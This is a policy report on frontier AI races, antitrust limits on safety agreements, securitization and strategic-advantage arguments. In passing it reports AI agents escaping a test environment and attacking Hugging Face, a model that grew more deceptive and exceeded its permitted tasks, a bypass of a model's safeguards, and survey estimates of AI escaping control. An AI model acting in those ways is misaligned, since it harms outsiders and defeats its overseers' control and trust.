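A model by the economist Li Gan separates the effect of rivalry from that of the externality. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), three AI companies divide their computing power between serving customers, safety research and research that makes models more capable. A company that arrives early has a better chance of a commercial prize, and it bears only a third of the extra danger its speed creates, counting only what the companies themselves would lose.

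Gan considers the period between AI that automates machine learning engineering and AI that outperforms human scientists in every field. For illustration, Gan assumes that racing companies spend half their computing power on capability research and get through this period in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. The 18-month and 75 percent figures come from an example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

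| Situation | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Companies race, but each counts all the danger it adds | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| No prize for speed, but each counts only a third of the danger | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| One rule sets the same pace for all | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

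Removing either cause eliminates most of the risk, because the two reinforce each other. A company that ignores two-thirds of the danger will accept much more of it for the same chance at the prize. Asking what percentage of the risk comes from rivalry is therefore misleading, because the answer depends on which cause is removed first. Gan attributes 91 percent to rivalry if the prize is removed first and 39 percent if the externality is removed first, an average of 65 percent. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75, the average falls to 44 percent.

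The model can't show that rivalry makes real companies race, because Gan set the strength of the contest at whatever level would make the model's companies spend half their computing power on capability research. It does show that impatience and the externality couldn't explain such a fast race by themselves. For periods shorter than about 13 months, no strength of contest produces the assumed behaviour.

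The results are more useful for comparing policies. If one company alone slows to the pace set by the common rule, its rivals slow down only partly, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent. Making every company spend 25 percent of its computing power on safety research, instead of 5 percent, lowers the chance only to 54 percent, because the companies respond by racing harder. Combining the extra safety research with the common pace lowers it to 4 percent.

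### When rivals can cooperate

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, treat safety as a collective action problem. Companies may all prefer a careful industry to a reckless one, yet each may be tempted to cut corners. Five things make cooperation more likely:

- each company trusts that the others will cooperate;
- all of them gain a lot if everyone cooperates;
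- a company loses little if it cooperates and the others don't;
- a company gains little by cheating while the others cooperate;
- all of them lose a lot if nobody cooperates.

A dangerous technology helps with the last of these, but it doesn't create trust or protect a company that slows down alone. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed a plan to address both gaps. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) calls for outside evaluators with access like that of employees to check whether a company keeps its promises. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would later seek wider agreements. Anthropic immediately committed to the evaluators. According to *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026), Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis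 Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed versions of the plan within hours.

Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29. They promised internal controls, a team to check those controls, outside audits and oversight by a board committee. The accord has no penalties and doesn't limit the speed of AI development, so Gan expects it to lower the risk somewhat without slowing the race.

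Amodei also thinks competition can make companies more careful. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them. Those companies then usually took more interest in the practice. Amodei calls this a "race to the top" and admits it works best for the leading company, whose lead also speeds up the field. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objects, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, that Anthropic is therefore drawing others into a race on speed as well as safety, and that its standards are still far too low. Recruitment can spread practices that look good to engineers, but it gives a company no obvious reason to develop its models more slowly.

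### Does safety cost speed?

All of these arguments depend on the assumption that precautions slow a company down. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also describes this trade-off. If safer models were quicker to build and easier to sell, a race would do little harm. Events at OpenAI in 2026 partly test this assumption.

In July, about 1,200 of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment, and hundreds of them attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In August, OpenAI said it had paused some training for two weeks while it improved security. Its largest planned training run remained on hold. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* contrasted OpenAI with Meta, which was speeding up.

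On September 28, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reported that in internal tests the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes went beyond the tasks it had permission to do. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, spoke of a "trade-off". Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* explains the trade-off: the model had become better at pushing through obstacles to finish a task, but worse at stopping to ask for permission.

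The decision supports the assumption that safety slows developers down, since OpenAI gave up its October launch. OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that its stricter requirements slow its releases. But a simple race model also predicts that a company with close rivals would launch anyway, and OpenAI didn't.

This is limited evidence of voluntary restraint. An agent that misreports its own work is a worse product, so OpenAI had a commercial reason to hold it back. OpenAI was also under unusual political pressure. Beaumont (2026) noted in *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* that the announcement came a day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, and rival companies had just called for a slowdown too. The August pause is better evidence because it came before that call and dealt with a danger to outsiders, although it followed a public embarrassment.

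Rivals also seem to affect how careful OpenAI is. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's 2025 safety framework allowed it to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Critics objected to this clause. It is a reasonable precaution for a company that fears losing to a reckless rival, but if every company adopted it, the least careful one could lower the standard for all.

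Staff at the leading companies share some of these concerns. In November 2026, Axios cited more than two dozen sources in reporting that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI doubted whether the companies' strongest unreleased models could be made safe. Some wanted training to stop, and some feared that executives would put profit before safety, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*. These fears don't prove that executives have done so. Anthropic told Axios it might hold models back even if doing so hurt the company, and it had already delayed the start of a recent model's training to strengthen security, according to Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*.

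The staff were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. This would protect the public from some kinds of misuse, but it wouldn't necessarily slow the race, because companies could still use unreleased models to help build the next ones. Rivals would also see less of what each company has, which makes a truce harder to keep in Fudenberg and Koh's model. Shelved releases are therefore a poor measure of how careful developers are. Pauses in training are a better measure, but outsiders know much less about them.

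### The case for more competition

Competition lawyers usually assume that competition makes companies more careful. A company that has to win customers from its rivals has a reason to make its product reliable, while a monopolist can neglect quality. *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir* (Loupia, 2026) reports that Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, has similarly argued that customers keep AI companies in check. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division under President Biden, says AI companies don't need to coordinate to make safe products.

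From this point of view, the danger is that a few large companies will use safety to protect themselves. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that heavy regulation would crush start-ups because only rich, established companies could afford to comply. *The "Safety" Cartel*, from the newsletter aicentral, points out that a company that helps set safety standards can influence whether a competitor's model reaches the market. The leading AI companies also have financial ties to the technology giants. Microsoft owns about 27 percent of OpenAI, and Amazon has a stake in Anthropic.

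Loupia describes a European case in which an agreement between rivals made products worse for the public. BMW, Daimler and the Volkswagen group had the technology to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required, but they agreed not to compete on this. In 2021 the European Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen €875 million, while Daimler avoided a fine because it had revealed the cartel. AI companies could likewise agree on a safety standard and then stop trying to exceed it. This objection applies less to a standard that sets only a minimum than to one that specifies exactly what companies must do.

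Both sides can be right, because they are thinking of different harms. Rivalry gives companies a reason to fix faults that customers notice, such as an agent that lies about its work or deletes their files. When the harm falls on outsiders, more rivals give customers more choice but don't make them choose the safer product. Reducing the number of companies isn't an obvious remedy. In Gan's model, the chance of catastrophe is 75 percent with three racing companies and 53 percent with two, but two racing companies are still far more dangerous than three under a common rule. The model also leaves out prices and the power that two remaining companies would have over everyone else.

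### How antitrust law obstructs safety agreements

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, an American antitrust law, bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements between rivals, such as price-fixing, as illegal whatever the motive. They judge others by the "rule of reason", which weighs how much an agreement harms competition against how much it helps. An agreement to slow AI development is legally risky because a court could see it as a deal to restrict output or innovation, as Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns.

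Good intentions are a weak defence in antitrust law. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned its members from competitive bidding. The society argued that engineers who competed on price would do dangerous work. The Court held that companies can't justify restraining competition by arguing that competition itself is harmful. AI companies would have to make a very similar argument to defend a joint slowdown.

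In September 2026, plaintiffs accused Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's AI company of illegally agreeing to slow down, which could harm paying subscribers (ABC15 Arizona, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, 2026). Publicly endorsing the same idea doesn't by itself prove an agreement, but companies that then discuss dates and limits in private would have a weaker defense.

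Other kinds of cooperation are legally much safer. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to judge qualifying research ventures and work on standards by the rule of reason. In a 2014 policy statement, the federal antitrust agencies said that properly designed sharing of technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust problems. Companies could probably share information about dangerous model behaviour in a similar way. But Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* cautions that the statement doesn't settle whether companies can coordinate on the pace of development or the timing of releases. More general guidelines on collaboration between competitors might have helped, but the agencies withdrew them in December 2024 and had not replaced them by July 2026, according to aicentral.

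So the law allows shared research more readily than a joint limit on speed, even though the limit reduces risk far more in Gan's model. Amodei therefore asked for an antitrust waiver that would let companies discuss such limits. Hanley and Rao call the industry's request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026). Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said that regulation plus an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning it would protect the leading companies from new competitors. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, thinks existing law leaves enough room for safety work and has offered to meet any company with a specific concern.

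The sceptics have a good case against a broad exemption. Companies allowed to discuss how fast to develop models could easily go on to discuss what to charge for them. A narrow waiver, limited to verified safety measures and with officials present, would reduce that risk, but it still wouldn't cover any company that refused to join.

Legislation avoids both problems. If Congress limited the pace of development, companies would be obeying a law instead of making a deal, and the limit would also bind companies that didn't want to slow down. In November, Amodei proposed legislation that would include audits, embedded evaluators and speed limits on AI systems that build their successors. Lawmakers would still have to keep the rules from shutting out smaller companies, perhaps by applying them only to the most powerful models. They would also have to answer the objection that American companies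 would slow down while Chinese ones caught up.

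## What changes when AI is treated as a national security matter?

A government that treats an AI model as a national security threat can act within hours. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from its two most advanced models, and by that evening Anthropic had switched both models off for everyone. By contrast, Congress can take years to pass a new law, and AI companies that want to slow down together have to worry about antitrust law.

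People who treat AI as a national security matter think the government's security powers suit the problem, because taxes and lawsuits are unlikely to deter a hostile government or a terrorist.

### How an issue becomes a security issue

Political scientists call the process securitization. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde, who set out the theory in 1998, saw security as a status that people give to an issue, not a fact about how dangerous it is. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025), in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, list the parts of the process:

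- a speaker, usually someone with authority, who describes a danger;
- a threat to the survival of something;
- the thing to protect, traditionally the state but sometimes all of humanity;
- an audience that accepts or rejects the speaker's account;
- an exceptional measure, such as secrecy or emergency powers, that the threat is supposed to justify.

Suppose a minister tells parliament that a foreign state will use a new AI model to shut down the electricity grid, and asks for the power to ban models by decree. The minister is the speaker, the attack is the threat, the nation is the thing to protect and parliament is the audience. If parliament grants the power, it has securitized AI. If parliament passes ordinary safety rules instead, the minister has made only a "securitizing move", and AI remains a matter for normal politics.

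The theory doesn't settle whether the threat is real, and Parliament could accept a false alarm or ignore a real threat. Officials can also start handling an issue as a threat without first persuading anyone. Wæver warned that governments might use the process to expand their power without good reason.

Later scholars noticed that people often talk about security without declaring an emergency. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells therefore separate talk of threats from talk of risks, adapting a scheme by Mark Rhinard and colleagues.

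| | Threat | Risk | Normal politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the speaker describes | Direct harm to something's survival | Conditions that could lead to harm | A problem that government can manage |
| What the speaker wants | Defence against the threat | Better management and resilience | A balance with other goals |
| What this justifies | Secrecy and exceptional measures | Precautions and safety margins | Compromise |

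### Threats and risks in American talk about AI

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells applied this scheme to 25 American texts and statements from government bodies, technical organisations and the press. They tagged passages with 30 codes, such as "regulation" and "adversary", then counted the codes and checked which ones appeared together.

Government bodies differed sharply in their language about AI. In President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, 20.3 percent of the tags were for regulation and 1.6 percent for militarization. In a 2019 report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the president and Congress, 3.3 percent were for regulation and 10.7 percent for militarization. The report also mentioned China 696 times. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells think an agency's mandate shapes its language. They also suspect that the party in power matters, since most of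 the threat-based documents came from Trump's first term, but they had too few documents to tell.

This evidence is weaker than the numbers make it look. A commission on national security will write about adversaries regardless of what AI can do, so its vocabulary partly reflects its mandate. Counting codes also can't show whether anyone was persuaded, and securitization, as the theory defines it, requires a persuaded audience.

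Most of the technical organisations wanted to protect humanity rather than one country, an approach scholars call macrosecuritization. The best-known example is the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement of 2023, which placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. An exception was *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay by the former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner, which presented China as a threat to the United States and the free world.

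The two kinds of security sometimes support each other. If a government makes AI developers stop their models from helping with biological weapons, it protects foreigners as well as its own citizens. Making developers guard their models against Chinese spies also keeps those models from criminals. States gave up their biological weapons programmes for national reasons before they negotiated a treaty banning such weapons, so self-interest can be a first step towards cooperation.

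Treating AI as a national security matter conflicts with reducing the danger it poses to all countries when a government cares more about beating a rival. The government may then militarize AI or develop it less carefully. In the worst case, a rival that feared falling permanently behind might bomb the country's data centres. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells conclude that the effect depends less on whom a government wants to protect than on how it describes the threat and which measures it chooses.

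Some writers prefer to speak of risks rather than threats, although they admit that constant talk of risk can make people feel permanently unsafe. They also point out that many proposals don't need a security argument. Biden's executive order on AI required developers of very large models to report on training and test results, and drug companies and aircraft makers already face similar requirements.

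### What officials mean by "safety"

Governments that agree AI is a security issue may still disagree about what they are securing. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (Guo and Zhang, 2026) compares official policy texts from the EU, the United States and China, dated between 2023 and 2025. For each set of texts, it records which terms appear within 15 words of each other. It then scores each pair on a scale where 0 means the terms appear together only as often as chance predicts and 1 means they always appear together.

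Guo and Zhang also drew a network of terms for each government and looked for the terms with the best-connected neighbours. They take these terms to be the points where officials exercise power.

| | EU | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terms closest to "safety" | Health (0.52), security (0.32) | Robustness (0.38), reliability (0.34) | Stability (0.24), testing (0.23) |
| Best-connected terms | Conformity assessment, notified body | Education, employment, finance | Generated content, labelling |
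| What AI is, on Guo and Zhang's reading | A product to certify | A system to improve | Infrastructure to keep stable |

The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, so Chinese texts don't make the distinction that English speakers argue about. If American and Chinese officials signed an agreement on "AI safety", the Americans might mean reliable software while the Chinese meant social order.

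The American result is fragile because it rests on very little text. In Guo and Zhang's data, "robustness" and "reliability" each appear in only 15 windows. A single use of a word puts it in 15 overlapping windows of 15 words, so each of these links probably depends on one passage. The European result rests on much more text, with "health" in 975 windows, though EU law often uses "health and safety" as a stock phrase.

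Guo and Zhang also argue that the three governments can't be competing over the same thing, as they regulate different things. This doesn't follow, since American and Chinese companies can compete for the same customers whatever their officials mean by safety. The American texts are partly out of date because they include Biden's order, which Trump rescinded in January 2025.

### From safety to security

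In 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and the United States renamed its own AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, presents both changes as signs of securitization and describes CAISI's new mandate as centred on national security.

Some officials in Britain called the launch of ChatGPT in late 2022 a "Sputnik moment", and British policymakers then hurried to fit AI into their existing cybersecurity plans. Muller (2025), in *Contesting the AI-Cybersecurity Nexus*, worries that relying on industry and technical experts for this work leaves less room for public debate about what AI is for.

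An institute's new name is weak evidence that its work has changed, partly because people define "safety" and "security" differently. Muller uses "safety" for guarding against misuse and "security" for defending systems against new threats. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives alignment with human values as an example of safety and protection from cyberattacks as an example of security. By the second definition, an institute that dropped safety would stop studying whether models do what people want. Britain's institute still studies that problem, and in August 2026 it published a report on one of that summer's incidents in which AI models broke out of their limits.

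### Government review before release

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with an unusual ability to find and exploit flaws in software. On June 2 President Trump signed an executive order in response, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It sets up a process with several steps:

1. Security agencies develop a classified test of how good AI models are at hacking and other cyber operations.
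2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and code-breaking, decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
3. Developers can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other "trusted partners".
4. The government and the developer choose those partners together, so that operators of hospitals, power grids and other critical systems can strengthen their defences early.

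The process is voluntary. The order rules out any licensing requirement and gives nobody a right to enforce the order in court. Just Security, a law and policy journal, argued that Trump couldn't lawfully have required licences without a law authorising them, and the order doesn't cite one.

There is a good case for involving the NSA. It knows about attacks and weaknesses that it can't discuss with a civilian regulator, and a published test could help an adversary learn which attacks the government can detect, as Tech Policy Press' *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* acknowledges. Early access also gives defenders time to fix flaws before attackers can use the model. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Assessing Trump's Executive Order on AI Oversight*, Matthew Ferren calls the order a good start but wants a more robust policy.

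However, the secrecy covers much more than the test. By early August the White House had decided not to publish the framework for reviewing models, according to *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026). It was still unpublished in mid-October, and *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) pointed out that outsiders didn't know which models it covered or whether companies could still share their models with foreign governments. The EU's AI Office can also demand access to models, but a public law sets out its powers.

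The test is also narrow, because a model that deceived its users or helped them make a biological weapon wouldn't be covered unless it was also good at cyber operations. The Congressional Research Service adds that a voluntary review will miss models whose developers decline to take part, and that 30 days may be too short to find the dangers.

### The June 2026 shutdown

On June 9 Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of its restricted model Mythos 5 with extra safeguards for public use. Researchers at Amazon then reportedly bypassed the safeguards and got the model to perform cybersecurity tasks that Anthropic had tried to block.

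On June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to bar all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It reportedly gave the company as little as 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationalities in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. It restored Fable 5 on July 1, after agreeing to look for security risks, report malicious activity and coordinate with the government on future models. Mythos 5 returned only for approved American organisations.

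Whether the shutdown was justified depends mainly on how much Fable 5 would have helped an attacker who already had other tools. Anthropic said other available models could do the same things and defenders did them routinely. More than a hundred cybersecurity leaders agreed in an open letter. A White House official told Politico that export controls were a last resort after the government had spent hours "begging" Anthropic to cooperate. Officials never publicly identified a specific threat, so outsiders can't tell who was right.

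The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* criticises the decision to use export controls. These usually target a defined use, such as building a weapon, but the Commerce Department used them to suspend the whole model for an entire class of people. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the suspension the worst kind of licensing because it came after the release and followed no agreed test.

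The episode only partly fits securitization theory, in which an audience has a chance to refuse. The Commerce Department described a danger to national security and took an exceptional measure, but it did so in a private letter. It didn't have to persuade Congress, the public or even other security experts before it acted, and nobody outside the administration had a chance to refuse.

The shutdown also made the government's voluntary requests harder to refuse, because companies can't rule out another order like the one on June 12. Two weeks after the shutdown, OpenAI limited the launch of its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of partners at the government's request, and on July 8 Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad release. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that companies now need permission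 in practice, because they have seen what can happen to one that resists. But OpenAI might have agreed without the shutdown, and one delayed launch is weak evidence of a licensing system.

The Center for American Progress, which is critical of Trump, accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. It objects to the lack of public rules and court review. In its example, a president could secretly give one party's campaign early access to a new model and deny it to the other's.

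### When a company's safeguards count as a threat

Anthropic was already in a separate dispute with the Pentagon. It had a $200 million defence contract and was the first leading AI company to put models on classified government networks. But it refused to let the military use its model, Claude, for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose.

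On March 3, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label the government usually reserves for foreign adversaries. The Pentagon ordered its offices to remove Claude within 180 days and barred contractors from using it in their defense work. Because Hegseth relied on two laws, Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts.

A federal judge in California ruled for Anthropic on August 27. One of the laws at issue defines a supply-chain risk as the danger that "an adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system, and the judge held that a company enforcing its contract's limits in good faith doesn't fit that definition. The judge also found that the government had violated Anthropic's right to free speech, according to Mealey's *Anthropic Largely Prevails In Suit Over Supply Chain Risk Designation*.

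A month later, the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The other law covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a system. The majority held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks is a form of manipulation, as National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026) explains. The judges wrote that they had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but that the definition depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

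The rulings don't strictly contradict each other, because they interpret different laws. The appeals judges said they had "no quarrel" with the conclusions of the California case, but the Pentagon's ban on Claude remains in force. Anthropic said it disagreed with the appeals court and was considering all its options, including further review, ETV Bharat reported.

The dispute shows how much framing can matter. Under the externality framing, a developer that prevents its product from killing people without human approval is taking a precaution, but a military planner sees a weapon that might refuse an order as unreliable, whatever the manufacturer's reasons. The planner's concern is reasonable, since no army wants a supplier to decide mid-war which missions it may carry out. But the Pentagon could have bought from another company without calling Anthropic a security risk. National Law Review's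 *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* (2026) warns that the government can now use a power associated with hostile suppliers against domestic companies whose restrictions get in its way.

### Speed, money, secrecy and trust

Speed is the clearest advantage of security powers. If Fable 5 really had given attackers a dangerous new weapon, switching it off would have been much better than suing after the damage. Security agencies can also get information that companies wouldn't publish, and they are used to thinking about people who deliberately evade safeguards, which an ordinary product regulator may not be.

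Security arguments can also attract money, but don't always. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to develop AI that matches the full range of human abilities. By contrast, Trump's June order relied on existing budgets. The Congressional Research Service noted that the Treasury hadn't specifically requested money for the order's new clearinghouse on software flaws.

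The costs come from the same features. Officials who act quickly and in secret make mistakes that are hard to discover and correct. The Atlantic Council's author would let the government keep emergency powers but put limits on them:

- The Commerce Department would publish its criteria for restricting a model, how much notice it must give and how a company can appeal.
- CAISI would evaluate the model, and officials could restrict it only after a written finding.
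- Congress would receive the finding within 48 hours.
- The restriction would expire after 30 days unless new evidence justified renewing it.

These limits would have allowed the June 12 order but required the government to explain it. They might not work if companies come to see testing as a trap. The paper points out that a developer may stop sharing information if what it tells CAISI can lead to a ban, so the thresholds for review shouldn't depend on what companies volunteer.

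Everyday harms also get less attention. Trump's order does not address AI tools that discriminate against job applicants or chatbots that harm children. Other laws could deal with those problems, so the omission matters only if security work draws attention away from them. RUSI sees a similar risk within cybersecurity. While governments concentrate on the most advanced models, organisations may neglect basic protections such as secure logins and training against phishing. RUSI also notes that in 2025 a Chinese state-sponsored group used a model already on the market to automate most of an attack on about 30 targets.

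Security measures can make allies less willing to depend on American AI. The shutdown showed them that a decision in Washington could end their access overnight. RUSI expects this to strengthen European efforts to build independent AI and to make Chinese models more attractive elsewhere, since anyone can download them and no government can easily switch them off. Singapore's national programme already builds on Alibaba's Qwen models. Cost and local languages also motivate such projects, so it is too early to say how much the shutdown contributed. If it did drive users to models that no one can recall, it would have weakened the control over dangerous capabilities that it was meant to preserve.

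### Do security professionals neglect loss of control?

People trained to look for enemies might overlook a danger that involves no enemy, such as an AI system that escapes human control by itself. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *AI and the Future of National Security*, surveyed 111 security practitioners and experts for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank. Of these, 87 percent worked or had worked for the US government, and the median respondent had ten years of government experience.

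The respondents worried most about misuse by adversaries, which 72 percent listed among the top three threats from advanced AI. Fifty-one percent listed automated disinformation. Thirty-nine percent listed weaknesses in AI systems that hackers could exploit, and the same share listed the gradual surrender of human decisions to AI.

They also took loss of control seriously. The median respondent put the chance that AI would operate outside human control within ten years at 33 percent, and 87 percent of respondents put it at 10 percent or more. One in four saw at least a 10 percent chance that AI would cause a global catastrophe by 2050. Among those who gave both an estimate of the risk of catastrophe and the highest risk they would accept, 61 percent gave an estimate at or above their limit.

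Some of these results are easy to overstate. The median estimate of the chance that AI will operate outside human control within ten years was 33 percent, and the middle half of the answers ran from 15 to 75 percent. Those figures do not support Tkeshelashvili's statement in Mauro (2026), *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*, that respondents are "very confident" this will happen. The 61 percent also includes people whose estimate equalled their limit rather than exceeding it.

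The sample probably overstates concern among security staff in general, because more than 93 percent of respondents had worked on AI policy, risk or strategy. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on the most powerful AI, supported the survey. On the other hand, the survey closed on July 15, six days before OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems, so the answers don't reflect the alarm that followed.

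The survey is therefore good evidence that security experts who know about AI don't ignore loss of control, but it doesn't show that their institutions are ready for it. According to Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, respondents were clear that no institution had a way to act on a warning sign of lost control. Only 26 percent thought it would be difficult or impossible for operators to detect and stop an AI agent that exceeded its limits, but 48 percent said it would depend entirely on how people had set up the system.

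Official policy also differs from what many practitioners want. The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". In the survey, 56 percent supported a ban on lethal autonomous weapons that act without human authorisation, and 52 percent supported a red line on using AI for mass surveillance. These positions are close to the limits that led the Pentagon to call Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

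The NSA's test of cyber skills could detect part of the risk that a model escapes, because a model that is good at hacking is better able to do so. The government would need a different test to learn whether a model would try to escape.

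## What follows if the aim is to lead in AI?

People who adopt the strategic advantage framing worry more about who will build a powerful AI model first than about who might steal or misuse it, which is what security officials worry about. They judge even safety rules partly by how the rules affect their own side's chance of leading.

Their argument has four premises:

- Advanced AI will give whoever controls it great economic and military power.
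- Whoever gets it first may be able to keep that power.
- Some leaders would use it much worse than others.
- Policy can change who leads.

President Trump puts the argument more briefly: "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, quote the slogan as a sign of how far the idea of a race has spread in Washington. But someone can accept all four premises and still want a modest lead rather than a crushing one, or a lead for an alliance rather than a single country.

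### Three plans for leading

Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* proposed an "entente strategy" in October 2024. A coalition of democracies would secure its supply chain, scale up its AI quickly and keep chips and chipmaking equipment from its adversaries. It would use its lead to gain military superiority, while offering a share of AI's benefits to countries that supported it. Amodei compares this offer to Atoms for Peace, the American programme that shared civilian nuclear technology in the 1950s. As more countries joined, the remaining adversaries would do better to accept the same bargain than to keep competing. Amodei hopes this would lead to an "eternal 1991", in which democracies keep the upper hand they had when the Soviet Union collapsed.

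Leopold Aschenbrenner wants a lead for similar reasons but expects it to matter even more. In "The Free World Must Prevail," a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he argues that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence, or AI far better than people at almost all mental work, could be as decisive as the technology gap in the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, but an American-led coalition defeated it in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost at least 20,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner puts that technology gap at 20 to 30 years and thinks superintelligence could produce one as large in a few years.

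He also fears that a dictator with superintelligence could rule forever. Past dictators relied on soldiers and police, who might refuse an order or join a coup. Robots that always obey would remove that check.

The case for the US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 doesn't depend on superintelligence. Trump had ordered a plan to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance", a phrase that *Mutually Assured Deregulation* cites. The plan would remove regulations that slow AI companies, speed up permits for data centres and help American firms export complete packages of chips, models and software to allies. It also calls for tighter enforcement of chip controls and for government tests of the national security risks of the most capable models. A government could want all this just to win customers and set technical standards, so the plan needs much weaker premises than Aschenbrenner's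 argument does, though it is also much less clear than his argument about when America would have won.

### How decisive could a lead be?

A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) sets out two conditions for a military advantage of this kind. The leader's capabilities would have to jump suddenly, because rivals could match or disrupt a gradual improvement. The leader would also have to be able to disarm a nuclear power, which could otherwise threaten to destroy the leader's cities.

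Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence could do this. Better sensors might find submarines and mobile missile launchers, swarms of tiny drones might sabotage them, and robot factories might build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. The political scientist James Fearon, whose work Rendall and colleagues discuss, replies that countermeasures could defeat these methods and would be hard for even a superintelligence to overcome. Fearon's argument is stronger for now, because an attacker would have to be confident of destroying nearly every weapon at the first attempt, without having rehearsed against a real opponent.

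The Gulf War is a poor guide to this question because Iraq had no nuclear weapons. It is better evidence for the smaller of two advantages described in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google head Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who founded the data company Scale AI. The smaller advantage, "subnuclear dominance", would let a state cripple a rival's infrastructure with cyberattacks or defeat its army with drones, but the rival's nuclear deterrent would still work. The larger one, a "strategic monopoly", would let a state do as it liked.

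Subnuclear dominance would still be very valuable, and frightening in the wrong hands. But a state that fell behind would survive and could try to catch up, which weakens the case for accepting almost any risk to lead.

### Does wide adoption matter more than invention?

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that a general-purpose technology such as electricity most benefits the country that adopts it most widely, even if the key inventions came from elsewhere. The technology delivers its benefits only after many industries have reorganised their work around it, which can take decades, so inventing a technology first rarely gives a country lasting power.

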